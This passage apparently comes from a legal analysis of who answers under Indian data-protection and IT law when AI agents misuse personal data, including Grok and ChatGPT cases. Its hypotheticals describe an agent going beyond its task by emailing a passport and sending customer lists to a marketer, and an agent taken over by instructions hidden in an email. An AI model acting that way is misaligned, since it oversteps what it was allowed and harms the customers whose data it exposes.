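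The worry about outdated rules applies most to testing before deployment. Sethi and Barat, who favour such tests, admit that the unpredictability of agents makes them less effective. Three months after passing, an agent may have new notes in its memory and run on a new model, which would make its certificate outdated even if the statute was still current. Duties to monitor an agent and report its failures are less likely to become outdated, because they do not depend on anyone predicting what it will do.

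### Where the two camps part

Both camps accept that existing law applies to people who use agents, and most advocates of new duties would exempt low-risk uses. They disagree on a few questions, some about the law and some that depend on data nobody has yet collected.

1. Can contract, consumer and negligence law assign responsibility for an act that nobody intended, including when the victim is a stranger to the contract?
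2. When an agent discloses personal data on its own initiative, does the DPDP Act identify one responsible party, or can the developer, the vendor and the deployer each point to another?
3. Can the operator of an agent claim safe harbour? Manish Tewari, an opposition MP, asked the government whether chatbots count as intermediaries. The minister replied that it depended on the service, what the AI system did and which provisions applied, as Nadkarni reports.
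4. Do the rules on synthetic media and the ministry's advisories already place enforceable duties on agents, or do they concern only content and platforms?
5. Will deployers keep logs and require human sign-off if no law tells them to? The existing-law camp expects fear of liability to be enough. Its opponents suspect that a company worried about lawsuits might prefer not to keep the evidence.
6. Does human sign-off catch enough errors to be worth requiring? A clerk who approves four hundred cancellations an hour is not checking them.
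7. How often do agents cause serious harm in India, and to whom? Without a count, one side can treat the Hugging Face break-in as a freak event and the other can treat it as a forecast.

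## Who answers when an agent misuses personal data

Once its duties start in May 2027, the DPDP Act will usually hold the deployer responsible when an agent misuses personal data, even if no one told the agent to do what it did. The Data Protection Board has not decided any cases yet, so the disputed points depend on the Act's wording and lawyers' opinions about it.

### The seller and its agent

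*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* defines its terms broadly enough to cover an agent. It uses "automated" for a digital process that can operate automatically "in response to instructions given or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" mean that a step counts even if nobody instructed the agent to take it. "Processing" means any wholly or partly automated operation on digital personal data, including retrieval, use and "disclosure by transmission". The agent therefore processed the traveller's data when it opened her passport file, and again when it emailed the file to the hotel.

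The agent itself cannot be liable. The Act places its duties on persons, a term that covers individuals, companies, the State and any other "artificial juristic person" (something the law treats as a person). Indian courts have long recognised Hindu idols as juristic persons, but no Indian law gives software that status. The law firm Poovayya & Co also concludes that an agent cannot be liable in Legal60's *Agentic AI Practical Approaches to Liability under Indian Law*, and expects courts to hold the developer or the deployer liable instead.

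The seller is a Data Fiduciary because it set the purpose (customer service) and chose the means (an agent that could open customer files and send email). Companies that make these decisions together can all be fiduciaries. Anyone who handles the data on the seller's behalf is a Data Processor. Section 8(1) makes the seller responsible for its own processing and its processors' work "irrespective of any agreement to the contrary". A contract clause making the vendor fully responsible would not protect the seller from the Board, though it might help the seller recover money from the vendor.

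The seller could object that it decided only to find the traveller a room, and that sending her passport was the agent's choice. If a fiduciary must have decided on each use of the data, then this use has no fiduciary, and the Act holds no one responsible for it.

This objection would also excuse fiduciaries from accidental disclosures, which the Act includes in its definition of a personal data breach. Their duties to prevent and report such disclosures would then never apply. The definition of a data fiduciary makes more sense if it identifies whoever is in charge of the processing as a whole, who then answers for mistakes made along the way, just as a seller answers for a clerk who attaches the wrong file.

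The objection is stronger when the agent does something unrelated to its task. Suppose the agent finished the rebookings, then compiled a list of frequent flyers and sent it to a marketing firm it found online. The seller never set that purpose. But section 8(5) requires a fiduciary to protect personal data "in its possession or under its control", and the customer files were both. The seller would have to show that its safeguards were reasonable, even if it persuaded the Board that it had not determined the purpose of sending the list.

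The same duty applies when an outsider takes over the agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads. The outsider can be a fiduciary for what they do with the data, because they are pursuing their own purpose, and is probably also committing a crime. Legal60 gives the example of a developer's employee who tampers with a shopping agent so that refunds go to the employee's bank account. A company that deployed such an agent would still have to explain why its safeguards did not stop the tampering.

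### When a vendor or developer becomes a fiduciary

The vendor's role depends on what it does with the data. If the seller runs the vendor's software on its own computers, the vendor may never handle a customer's file and is neither a fiduciary nor a processor. If the vendor hosts the agent, it is a processor. The model's developer is probably a processor too, because the text the agent sends to the developer's servers includes customer data.

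A fiduciary may use a processor to serve its customers only under a valid contract. EY's *Data fiduciaries* adds that the contract must define the scope, purpose and methods of the processing. Nobody can list an agent's methods in advance, but a contract can list the kinds of data the agent may open, the tools it may use and the types of recipient it may contact. The Act has no rule for processors that hire other processors, so if only the vendor has a contract with the developer, the seller needs the vendor to include these limits in that contract.

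Either company becomes a fiduciary if it uses the data for its own purposes, most obviously for training. In *India's AI companies have a data privacy problem*, Siddiqui describes someone who joins an app to track their monthly spending. Years later, the company uses the stored purchase records to train software that judges creditworthiness. The user is unlikely to have agreed to that at sign-up. Similarly, a vendor that keeps the traveller's messages to improve its next agent needs her consent or another legal ground, and the seller's permission is not enough.

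It is harder to classify a vendor that has no purpose of its own but decides how the agent handles data. Datta, Dhanoa and Rishikaa argue in *Data privacy considerations surrounding AI use in India* that if one company determines the purpose and another the means, both are fiduciaries. But the definition of a fiduciary refers to purpose *and* means, so the Board could decide that a fiduciary must have a say in both.

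*Decoding fiduciaries and processors the DPDPA lens*, by the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, separates the essential means of processing from practical choices such as which software to use. Under this distinction, a hosting company that chooses only server specifications has little say over the processing. European regulators draw the same line, and treat the choice of which data to process and who may see it as essential. An agent does not fit neatly into either category, because choosing software is a practical choice, but this software then selects the data and the recipient.

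Suppose the vendor's standing instructions required the agent to attach a customer's travel documents to every hotel email, and the seller never saw those instructions. The vendor would have decided which data went to whom, so the Board could reasonably treat it as a fiduciary alongside the seller. If the instructions did not cover documents and the model's output led to the attachment, both the vendor and the developer would probably remain processors, because neither decided anything about the customer's file.

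Processors have very few duties under the Act. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Obligations of Data Processors vis-à-vis Data Fiduciaries under the DPDP Act, 2023* describes the Act as centred on fiduciaries, with processors subordinate to them. The duties to secure data and report breaches fall on the fiduciary alone. If the vendor knows its agents often attach the wrong files and doesn't disclose it, the Board can penalise the seller but probably not the vendor.

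Officials have pursued an AI system's deployer rather than its developer at least once, though under the IT laws. In January 2026, after people had used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images from photos of women, MeitY sent a notice to the social network X, which deployed Grok, and not to xAI, which developed it. *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* (Kazia and Kittane, 2026) treats this as a warning to companies that deploy other people's AI. The case is weak evidence for that, because xAI had bought X the year before.

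### Consent for a task nobody has planned

The seller also needs a lawful ground for using the traveller's data, either her consent or one of the "legitimate uses" in section 7. Consent must be specific, and it covers only the data necessary for the purpose in the notice she received. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks for its user's phone contacts. Even if the user agrees, the consent does not cover them, because the app does not need them to provide telemedicine.

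The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) require the notice to itemise the data and describe specifically the goods, services or uses involved. They do not require a list of the agent's steps. For example, a seller could explain in the notice that it will use the customer's name, contact details and booking to rebook them and find them a room if an airline cancels their flight. That description is specific even though nobody knows yet which hotels the agent will contact.

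An open-ended purpose is a bigger problem. "To assist you with your needs" would probably not be specific enough, though it accurately describes what many general assistants do. An agent may also come across useful data that the notice doesn't cover, such as an old email in which the traveller mentioned a heart condition. The email might help it choose a better room, but it should ask her before using it. That is easy while she is chatting with it, but much harder if she is asleep and her phone is dead.

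Section 7 may suit agents better than consent. Under section 7(a), a company can use data that someone has voluntarily provided for a specified purpose, unless that person has indicated that they do not consent. In one of the Act's illustrations, which is close to an agent's work, a woman messages an estate broker, shares her personal data and asks for help finding a flat. The broker may use the data to look for one and isn't expected to say in advance which listings they will check. When she no longer needs help, the broker must stop using her data. Kazia and Kittane think this ground also lets an AI system answer a user's prompt without asking for consent to use the personal data in it.

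There are three difficulties with relying on section 7(a):

- It covers data that people provide about themselves. If a user pastes a friend's medical report into a prompt, the friend has provided nothing.
- The Act defines "specified purpose" as the purpose in the fiduciary's notice, yet section 5 requires a notice only with a request for consent. A company relying on section 7(a) should probably give a notice anyway, to avoid an argument about whether it had a specified purpose.
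- Section 7(a) has no express limit to necessary data, unlike the section on consent. The Board might read one in, or it might allow an agent more freedom with data that a user volunteered.

The other legitimate uses are narrower. One covers employment and protecting an employer from loss, which could support an agent that searches a company's own access logs for leaked trade secrets. Another covers helping people during a disaster. A severe cyclone might qualify, but a storm that closes one airport for a night probably would not. Kochar (2026), in *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act And The DPDP Rules, 2025*, points out that section 7 is a closed list, so a company cannot add a use just because it seems reasonable.

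If a fiduciary relies on consent and someone disputes it, section 6(10) requires the fiduciary to prove that it gave notice and obtained consent. The individual can also withdraw consent, and the fiduciary must then stop using her data within a reasonable time, make its processors stop, and erase the data unless the law requires it to be kept. If an agent has saved "prefers aisle seats, travels with her son" in its memory, the fiduciary must find that copy too. Before May, sellers should find out where their agents store such notes.

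### Personal agents and agents that browse the web

The DPDP Act does not apply to personal data that an individual processes "for any personal or domestic purpose". This exempts someone who uses an agent to invite friends to a party, but not a freelancer who uses one to send invoices, because invoicing is work.

The company that runs the party agent is not an individual, so it cannot claim this exemption. But it could argue that it only processes the guest list on the user's behalf, which would make it a processor. The exempt user would then be the only possible fiduciary, and the thirty friends would have nobody to hold responsible. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) avoids this by stating in its preamble that the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, but the Indian Act has no such statement.

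A better reading is that a company running a personal agent determines enough of the purpose and means to be a fiduciary. It decides what the agent remembers, where it stores the guest list and which other companies receive it. But the friends never dealt with the company, so it would have neither their consent nor a claim that they volunteered their data. Under a literal reading, almost any company whose hosted assistant reads a user's inbox would be breaking the law with respect to the people who wrote the emails. The Board is unlikely to want that result, but it will have to find a way to avoid it. If the agent runs entirely on the user's own laptop, no company handles the data, so no company could be the fiduciary.

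The Act exempts public personal data only if the individual made it public or caused someone to do so, or if someone else published it under a legal obligation. Kazia and Kittane call this exemption broad and think it covers data scraped from public web pages and social media profiles. Datta and colleagues also treat web scraping of public sources as exempt. But King Stubb & Kasiva warns in *How Does the DPDP Act Regulate AI Training and Automated Decision-Making* that information is not exempt just because it is on the internet, and recommends checking each source separately.

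King Stubb & Kasiva's reading fits the text better. If a woman writes on her public blog that she has moved to Kochi, the Act does not apply when an agent uses that fact. The exemption does not cover the same fact if her cousin posts it without asking her, nor does it cover a leaked customer database. A browsing agent usually cannot tell who first published a fact or whether they had permission.

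An agent may draw conclusions from public data that are not themselves public. For example, an agent that compares a woman's running times, photographs and restaurant reviews might write "probably pregnant" in its notes. She published the information but not the conclusion, so the exemption should not cover the note. A deployer could avoid most of these questions by limiting its agent to a list of approved sites for tasks involving named people.

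Another exemption, important to India's outsourcing industry, covers Indian companies that process data about people outside India under a contract with a foreign client. Most of the duties, including notice, consent and breach reporting, do not apply to that work. Sections 8(1) and 8(5) still apply, so a call centre in Gurugram that uses an agent to serve customers in Ohio must answer for its processors and secure the customers' data. It does not have to report a breach to the Indian Board, though other countries' laws may require it to report one.

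### Is the passport file a notifiable breach?

If the traveller uploaded her passport so that the seller could check her in for an international flight, the seller probably had no right to send the scan to the hotel. The seller could argue that Indian hotels check guests' identity documents, so sending the scan ahead was part of arranging her stay. But this hotel had asked only for a name and an arrival time, and she could have shown her passport at the desk.

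Sending it was also very likely a personal data breach. The Act defines a breach as any unauthorised processing, or any "accidental disclosure, acquisition, sharing, use, alteration, destruction or loss of access", that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the data. The disclosure was unauthorised because permission to open a file is not permission to send it to anyone, and accidental because no person at the seller intended to share it. The passport is now in a stranger's inbox, so it is no longer confidential. A lawyer for the seller might still argue that the disclosure was authorised, because the agent had permission to open the file and send email, and that it was not accidental, because the agent selected the attachment.

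The Indian Act requires a company to notify the Board and every affected individual of any personal data breach, however small. Under the GDPR, a company need not tell the regulator about a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must tell the individuals affected only when the risk is high. In India, one email to the wrong hotel is enough to require notice, so an error-prone agent that handles thousands of bookings a week could generate a great many notices.

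Under Rule 7, the seller must tell the traveller and the Board "without delay" once it becomes aware of the breach. The notice to the traveller must explain what happened, the likely consequences, what the seller is doing about it, how she can protect herself, and whom to contact. The seller must also send the Board a fuller report within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless the Board allows more time. If the agent sends the file on Friday night and the seller first learns of it when the hotel's manager phones at ten on Saturday, the full report is due by ten on Tuesday.

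The Rules do not explain when a company "becomes aware" of something its agent did. For example, an agent might record on Friday night that it attached the wrong file, but nobody might read the note until Monday. The reporting period should normally start when a responsible person finds out, but the Board may not be lenient with a company that ignored its agent's notes. It would be safer for the seller to have such notes trigger an alert and to count the reporting period from that alert.

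The full report must also include "any findings regarding the person who caused the breach". An agent is not a person, so the seller would have to describe who gave it access to the passport scans and why. CERT-In's directions of April 2022 may already impose a shorter deadline. They require companies to report data breaches and leaks within six hours of noticing them, and they do not depend on the DPDP timetable.

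Cancelling the other customer's ticket may also be a notifiable breach. The booking is personal data, and the agent altered it by accident. If that compromised the integrity of the record, the seller must notify that customer and the Board. An accidental change to a correct record seems to be an "alteration", even though the seller might argue that the record is still correct because the ticket is in fact cancelled.

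Section 8(3) is less useful to that customer. It requires a fiduciary to ensure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if the data is likely to inform a decision affecting the individual, or if the fiduciary is likely to disclose it to another fiduciary. In the ticket case, both customers' records were correct, but the agent picked the wrong one. The section is more relevant when an agent invents data. Kazia and Kittane give the example of an AI system that fills gaps in an employee's file before an assessment. If it invents a disciplinary warning and a manager relies on it, the employer has probably breached this duty.

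A breach does not prove that the seller's security was inadequate, because section 8(5) requires only "reasonable security safeguards", and a reasonable safeguard can fail. Kazia and Kittane argue instead that India, unlike the EU, requires companies to succeed in preventing breaches, because the section refers to safeguards "to prevent" a breach. Even on the more lenient reading, the seller has little evidence that its safeguards were reasonable. Rule 6 requires measures to control access to the computers that hold personal data, along with encryption or similar protection, logs and backups. An agent looking for hotel rooms had access to every customer's passport scan, and the seller could have withheld that access without making the rebooking any harder.

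### The penalties

The Act's highest penalty is ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion), or about $28 million at the exchange rate Kazia and Kittane used. One crore is ten million rupees.

| Breach | Maximum penalty | Example involving an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to take reasonable security safeguards | ₹250 crore | The agent can open every customer's passport scan |
| Failing to notify the Board or an affected individual | ₹200 crore | The seller learns of the hotel email and keeps quiet |
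| Breaking the rules on children's data | ₹200 crore | The agent tracks a child's behaviour to target advertising |
| Breaking the extra duties of a Significant Data Fiduciary | ₹150 crore | A large travel platform skips its yearly audit |
| Breaking any other provision | ₹50 crore | The agent uses data for a purpose outside the notice |
| An individual's breach of their own duties | ₹10,000 | A customer files a frivolous complaint |

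These are maximums, and the government can raise them to at most twice the original figures. The Board can impose a penalty only after an inquiry and only if it finds that the breach is "significant", which the Act does not define. A company could therefore have to report one misdirected passport without being penalised for it. All penalties go to the government, not the traveller.

Section 33 lists what the Board must consider when it sets the amount:

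- the nature, gravity and duration of the breach
- the type of personal data involved
- whether the breach was repetitive
- whether the person made a gain or avoided a loss
- what the person did to limit the harm, how quickly and how well
- whether the penalty is proportionate and effective as a deterrent
- the likely effect of the penalty on the person who has to pay it.

Repetition may count heavily against deployers of agents. An agent with a bad instruction can email the wrong file to every customer until someone changes the instruction, whereas a clerk who does so once may be more careful next time. The Act doesn't make clear whether forty such emails are one breach or forty. But a seller that switches the agent off within the hour, asks the hotel to delete the file and warns the traveller can expect a smaller penalty. The Board can also accept a voluntary undertaking from the seller,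 such as agreeing to limit the agent's access, and drop the case as long as the seller keeps its promise.

Once the Board has penalised a company at least twice, it can advise the government to block public access to the company's service in India. For a website that sells travel, a block could be worse than a large fine.

### When a precaution pays

These penalties will change what deployers do only if they expect the Board to impose them. If a company considers nothing but penalties, a precaution pays when

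cost < fall in the chance of a breach × chance of enforcement × penalty.

Suppose the seller can buy and maintain software for ₹300,000 a year that stops its agent from attaching identity documents to emails, and that this would cut the yearly chance of a significant breach from 10% to 2%. The table shows how much the software would save in penalties in an average year. All the figures are invented except the ₹250 crore maximum penalty.

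| Chance that a breach leads to a penalty | Penalty of ₹1 crore | Penalty of ₹10 crore | Penalty of ₹250 crore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | ₹0 | ₹0 | ₹0 |
| 1% | ₹8,000 | ₹80,000 | ₹2,000,000 |
| 5% | ₹40,000 | ₹400,000 | ₹10,000,000 |
| 25% | ₹200,000 | ₹2,000,000 | ₹50,000,000 |

The top row applies until May 2027. After that, a company facing the maximum penalty should buy the software even if the chance of enforcement is only 0.2%. If the likely penalty is ₹1 crore, the chance has to be above 37.5% to justify buying it. A small travel seller is probably closer to the ₹1 crore column, because the Board must consider the penalty's effect on it. The Act therefore gives small deployers the weakest incentive to buy the software, and they may also be the least likely to have a security team.

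The chance of enforcement may be low even if the Board is fully staffed. Section 27 lets the Board open an inquiry into a deployer after a breach report, an individual's complaint, a government reference or a court's direction, but not on its own initiative. An individual must try the company's complaints procedure before going to the Board. Someone who never learns that an agent emailed her passport to a hotel will not complain, so enforcement depends heavily on companies reporting their own breaches.

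Sellers may be tempted not to report a breach. Suppose a reported breach has a 20% chance of leading to a ₹1 crore penalty for poor security, and the Board would discover only 5% of unreported ones. Reporting then costs the seller an average of ₹0.2 crore. Staying silent carries a 5% chance of paying both the security penalty and a penalty for failing to report, so it is cheaper on average unless the seller expects the second penalty to be more than ₹3 crore. The Board could impose far more than that, but companies won't expect it to until it has done so a few times. The seller also has to consider that the hotel already has the email and could reveal the breach.

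The formula leaves out lost customers, lawsuits and the smaller penalty a careful company could expect if something still went wrong. Including them might make the software worth buying at much lower rates of enforcement. These factors would have less influence on the vendor, which the traveller has probably never heard of. As a processor, the vendor faces almost no risk of a penalty from the Board, so it has little reason under the DPDP Act to spend ₹300,000 on the same fix unless the seller's contract requires it, even though one repair at the vendor could protect all its customers.

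## Whether an agent's operator can claim the intermediary exemption

Section 79 of the IT Act offers a safe harbour defence that the DPDP Act lacks. It is little use against the Data Protection Board, because the DPDP Act takes priority where the two conflict. A company that runs an agent in its own business will almost certainly fail if it tries to use this defence by arguing that the user asked for the message and the company only supplied the service. A company that hosts other people's agents has a better case, but that case weakens as its own software makes more of the decisions.

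### The definition and the conditions

Section 2(1)(w) of *The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000) defines an intermediary "with respect to any particular electronic records" as someone who handles those records on another person's behalf. Its examples include telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, payment sites and online marketplaces.

Because the test applies to each record separately, a company can be an intermediary for some records and not for others. Suppose a hotel uploads a listing to the travel seller's website and falsely says it has a swimming pool. The seller is an intermediary for that listing. If the seller's agent then tells a customer that the pool is heated, which the hotel never claimed, that message is the seller's own, and the seller is not an intermediary for it.

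The Act's other category is the originator, a person who sends, generates, stores or transmits an electronic message, or causes this to happen. The definition excludes intermediaries, so a company cannot be both originator and intermediary for the same message. But a message can have two originators, for instance when one person causes another to generate it.

To claim the exemption, an intermediary must also meet the conditions in section 79, which Indian Kanoon's *Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000) reproduces. The claim against it must concern third-party information, data or links. The intermediary's role must also be limited to giving access to a system that carries or hosts other people's information, or else it must not initiate the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the content. In both cases it must observe due diligence, which since February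 has included duties on synthetic media.

A telephone company passes these tests easily because it does not decide who calls whom or what they say, whereas an agent is useful largely because it starts messages, chooses recipients and writes the text.

### Three kinds of operator

The table shows how the conditions apply to a platform that hosts its users' agents, a company that runs its own agent, and a chatbot that answers from its own model.

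| Condition | Platform hosting users' agents | Company running its own agent | Chatbot answering from its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on another person's behalf | Usually | No | Arguable, since it serves the user |
| Third-party information | Yes for users' text and files, doubtful for text from the platform's model | No | Yes for the prompt, probably not for the answer |
| Does not initiate the transmission | Usually met, if the user starts the task | Not met | Arguably met, since the user asks first |
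| Does not select the receiver | Met if the user names the recipient | Not met | Met, since the answer goes to the user |
| Does not select or modify the content | Depends on who supplies the model | Not met | Probably not met |
| Due diligence | Required | Cannot rescue the claim | Probably cannot rescue the claim |

The travel seller is the easy case because its agent emailed the hotel as part of the seller's own business, chose the recipient and selected the passport file. The traveller supplied the passport, so the seller might argue that the file was third-party information. But she did not ask anyone to send it to the hotel, and her complaint would be about the decision to send it.

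The question is harder when a company hosts agents that its customers build. Suppose a property broker builds an agent to win back clients, and a company in Bengaluru runs it on its servers. The agent falsely tells several clients that a rival broker has a conviction for fraud, and the rival sues the company for defamation.

The platform did little more than an email provider does if the broker wrote the accusation into the agent's instructions and supplied the list of clients. Its claim that the information was someone else's is much weaker if the broker asked only for "persuasive messages" and the platform's own model invented the conviction. A platform that rents out computing power to customers who bring their own models is closer to a web host. The same company could therefore qualify for the exemption for some customers' agents but not others.

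A platform could strengthen its claim to the exemption by having users choose the recipients and approve the final text. The user would then be making the choices that section 79 forbids an intermediary to make. This would not help the travel seller, because the person approving the text would be its own employee.

A company that loses the exemption, or never had it, is liable only if the claim against it succeeds under ordinary law. The rival broker would still have to prove defamation.

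### Active and passive intermediaries

Most Indian case law on section 79 comes from disputes over music, shoes and advertisements. In *MySpace v Super Cassettes* (2016), the owner of the T-Series music label sued the social network because users had uploaded its songs without permission. MySpace had converted the uploads into another format and placed advertisements alongside them, and a single judge had held it liable.

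A two-judge bench of the Delhi High Court reversed that ruling. It held that automatically changing the format did not modify the content, and that general awareness of piracy on the site did not amount to knowledge of particular infringing songs. Once the label identified specific songs, MySpace had to take them down.

An agent's host can use the second point directly, because knowing that some agents send defamatory messages is different from knowing that the broker's agent has sent one. The first point helps the host less, even though everything an agent does is automated. In *MySpace*, a user had already chosen the song and the software changed only its format. An agent that selects what to allege about a rival changes far more than the format, even if no employee sees the message.

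*Christian Louboutin v Nakul Bajaj* (2018) reached the opposite result. The shoe designer sued Darveys.com, a members-only website that sold luxury goods and promised they were authentic. The judge listed more than twenty activities that could make an online marketplace an active participant in sales, such as guaranteeing quality, storing goods, packing them and promoting them to members. Darveys did enough of these to lose the protection it claimed. The court ordered it to disclose its sellers and to stop using the designer's name in the hidden tags that search engines read.

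That list could hurt a platform that does more than rent out computing power. A company that writes an agent's default instructions, selects its tools, advertises its reliability and takes a share of each sale closely resembles Darveys. But another bench of the same court weakened this approach in *Amazon v Amway* (2020), a dispute over the online sale of direct-selling companies' products, by holding that section 79 does not distinguish between active and passive intermediaries. A platform can therefore argue that only the activities listed in section 79 are relevant. This argument helps an agent platform less than a marketplace, because agents often perform those activities too.

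In *Google v DRS Logistics* (2023), a removals company objected that people who searched for its trademark, Agarwal Packers and Movers, saw advertisements for its competitors, because Google had let them buy the trademark as a keyword. The Delhi High Court held that this was not an infringement without something more, such as an advertisement that confused customers. But it also held that Google ran an advertising business and actively took part in using the trademarks and choosing who saw the advertisements, so it could not rely on the section 79 exemption if an advertisement did infringe.

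Of the Delhi cases, this one has the most in common with an agent's situation, because it concerns software that automatically chooses what to show to whom. If a shopping agent recommends hotels that pay its operator a commission, the operator should expect a court to treat it as the Delhi courts treated Google, rather than as they treated MySpace.

The government has raised similar questions about Meta. In August, officials were reviewing whether a company that actively selects and promotes content counts as an intermediary (IBC World News, *Govt urges Meta to control harmful AI content*, 2026). By September, they were also questioning Meta's intermediary status in relation to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (Hindustan Times, *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads*, 2026). If selecting content is enough to lose that status, few operators of AI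 agents could keep it.

### ChatGPT in the Calcutta High Court

Only one of these decisions concerns generative AI, and the Calcutta High Court issued it on 20 May 2026. IndiaMART, a marketplace where businesses buy from one another, complained that ChatGPT left out links to its site and sent users directly to its sellers' websites. OpenAI explained that IndiaMART was on a US government list of "notorious markets" associated with intellectual property infringement. IndiaMART replied that Taobao, Shopee and other marketplaces on the same list still appeared in ChatGPT's answers, according to the law firm JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026).

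IndiaMART, rather than OpenAI, argued that ChatGPT was an intermediary. The IT Rules require intermediaries to respect users' constitutional rights, and IndiaMART read this as a ban on discrimination. OpenAI argued that it was an originator and so did not owe that duty, as Sourav reports in *ChatGPT Is ‘Originator’, Not ‘Intermediary’ Under IT Act*. The argument worked, but someone who sues OpenAI over a false answer from ChatGPT could now quote the company's own case that the answers are not third-party content.

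At a hearing in IndiaMART's case on 24 December 2025, when OpenAI was not represented, the court saw signs of bias in ChatGPT's results but waited to hear from OpenAI before granting any relief, according to Legal Era's *Calcutta High Court Calls Out Prima Facie Bias In ChatGPT Results*. But in May, Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur refused the order IndiaMART wanted. No contract, statute or constitutional provision gave IndiaMART a right to appear in ChatGPT's answers.

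He compared a search engine to a directory that points to existing pages, whereas a language model generates a new answer. In his provisional view, this made ChatGPT an "active participant" and an originator. Strictly, the originator would have to be OpenAI, because the Act's definition covers only persons. The judge recognised this difficulty, observing that the definition was written when only humans or legal entities could originate messages.

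He also considered the opposing argument that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user enters a prompt. On that view, the user supplies the intent and the AI is only a resource (LiveLaw, *No 'Right To Visibility' Exists On Private AI Platforms*, 2026). The argument implies that the user would be the originator and ChatGPT the intermediary (Mohapatra, *Generative AI*, 2026).

The argument has some force when the user dictates most of the result, as when a person pastes in a letter and asks for a Hindi translation. It has much less force for an agent. The duty manager at the travel seller asked for rebookings and rooms and did not mention a passport. The more an agent works out for itself, the less its operator can attribute to the user. Even where the user did cause the message, the company that generated it could also be an originator.

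But the order is weak authority. SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India's IT Act?* reports that the order contains both a statement that OpenAI "is not an 'intermediary'" and a warning that the question was "complicated and vexed" and needed expert evidence at trial. The judge did not need to settle the question because he thought IndiaMART would lose even if ChatGPT were an intermediary. OpenAI was also not trying to claim the exemption, so nobody in the case made the best argument for giving it to an AI company.

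That trial will probably never take place. IndiaMART appealed, but on 17 November 2026 its lawyer told the court that the parties had settled. The judges dismissed the appeal without considering it, according to Basak's order in *Indiamart Inter Mesh Limited vs Open Ai Inc. And Ors* (2026). The May order remains a provisional view that other courts may follow or ignore. It is still the best available guide to how an Indian judge might approach an agent, and it suggests that the agent's operator is unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

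Justice Kapur also asked for liability to be set through legislation, "not only through Government Advisories", and divided between developers and users according to their control over the system and participation in it. This resembles the graded liability in the India AI Governance Guidelines, whose committee had also found the Act's categories unclear.

### What the government says, and what it did about Grok

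Two months after the Calcutta order, Manish Tewari questioned the government about chatbots and asked whether it would issue guidelines to separate AI systems that help users reach other people's content from those that generate their own. Jitin Prasada told the Lok Sabha, Parliament's lower house, in a written reply on 29 July that a system's status depended on the nature of the service and its functions, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). He did not adopt Tewari's distinction, and said only that the government would follow its usual procedures if it found new rules necessary.

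The reply is correct, since the Act defines an intermediary by what it does with a particular record. But a company such as the operator of the property broker's agent would learn from the reply only that the details matter, and could not use it to work out its status in advance. A minister's answer also does not bind a court.

MeitY had already faced this question on 2 January 2026, when it sent X a notice about sexual images of women that Grok had generated. The ministry told X to remove the images, review how Grok worked and report back within 72 hours. It warned that X could lose its section 79 exemption if it did not comply.

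X said publicly that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In effect, X was arguing that the user is the originator. That argument is weaker for Grok than for a private chatbot, because Grok often posted the pictures from its own account, in public replies on X. Although the user's request was third-party information, the reply came from X's own product.

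The ministry considered X's first response inadequate. On 11 January officials told reporters that X had admitted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. A few days later X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The exchange got quick results but did not settle whether X was an intermediary for the pictures Grok generated.

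In threatening to withdraw X's section 79 protection, MeitY assumed that the protection might cover the pictures. If X was their originator, section 79 never protected it from claims over them, and MeitY had no such protection to withdraw. X still had a great deal to lose if the protection for its users' ordinary posts was withdrawn, which may explain why the warning worked. A company that sells only an agent and runs no social network would have less reason to fear the same letter, though MeitY could still tell it that it was breaking other laws.

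In September 2025, the Karnataka High Court strengthened the ministry's position in *X Corp v Union of India*. X had challenged Sahyog, a government portal through which officials tell platforms to remove unlawful content. They rely on section 79(3)(b), under which an intermediary loses the exemption if it fails to act quickly after a government notification. X argued that they should instead use section 69A, the Act's separate blocking power, which has more safeguards. The judge dismissed the petition, treating the exemption as conditional on obeying the law and holding that a foreign company could not claim the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to citizens. X appealed to a larger bench of the same court in November 2025.

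The case was about other people's posts, so it does not help decide who originates an agent's message, but it matters to companies that host agents and do qualify for the exemption. If officials notify the Bengaluru platform that an agent on its servers is committing fraud, Section 79(3)(b) requires the platform to quickly remove the unlawful material or disable access to it, without damaging the evidence. The section was written for posts and files and does not mention stopping a running program. In practice, the platform would have to switch off the agent, since deleting its fraudulent messages achieves little if it can send more.

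### Whose act was the cancellation?

The analysis so far covers complaints about content. The customer whose ticket the agent cancelled has no such complaint, and section 11 of the IT Act is more useful to that customer. It attributes an electronic record to its originator if the originator sent it, if a person with authority sent it on the originator's behalf, or if it came from an information system "programmed by or on behalf of the originator to operate automatically".

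The third case fits the travel seller well. The seller's agent sent the airline a request to cancel the ticket. The vendor had programmed the agent on the seller's behalf, and it ran without anyone approving each step. The request was therefore the seller's, and the seller cannot disown it by telling the airline that the software sent it.

Section 11 requires only that someone programmed the *system* to operate automatically. The vendor did that when it connected the cancellation tool and let the surrounding software run the model's requests. A lawyer for the seller could object that nobody programmed the language model to cancel this ticket, because the model learned from examples and no programmer wrote or expected its request. But if that objection succeeded, the cancellation would be attributed to nobody, and the airline, which cannot see what software the seller uses, would have to bear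 the uncertainty.

Section 11 is less helpful when the airline should have noticed that something was wrong, for example if the agent cancelled four hundred tickets in a minute or an outsider had taken it over with instructions hidden in an email. The preamble to the IT Act refers to a United Nations model law on electronic commerce, which includes rules on when a recipient may rely on a message and when it should have realised there was an error. Parliament copied the model law's rule on automatic systems into section 11 but left out the rules on reliance and error, so a court would have to fill the gap from general contract law.

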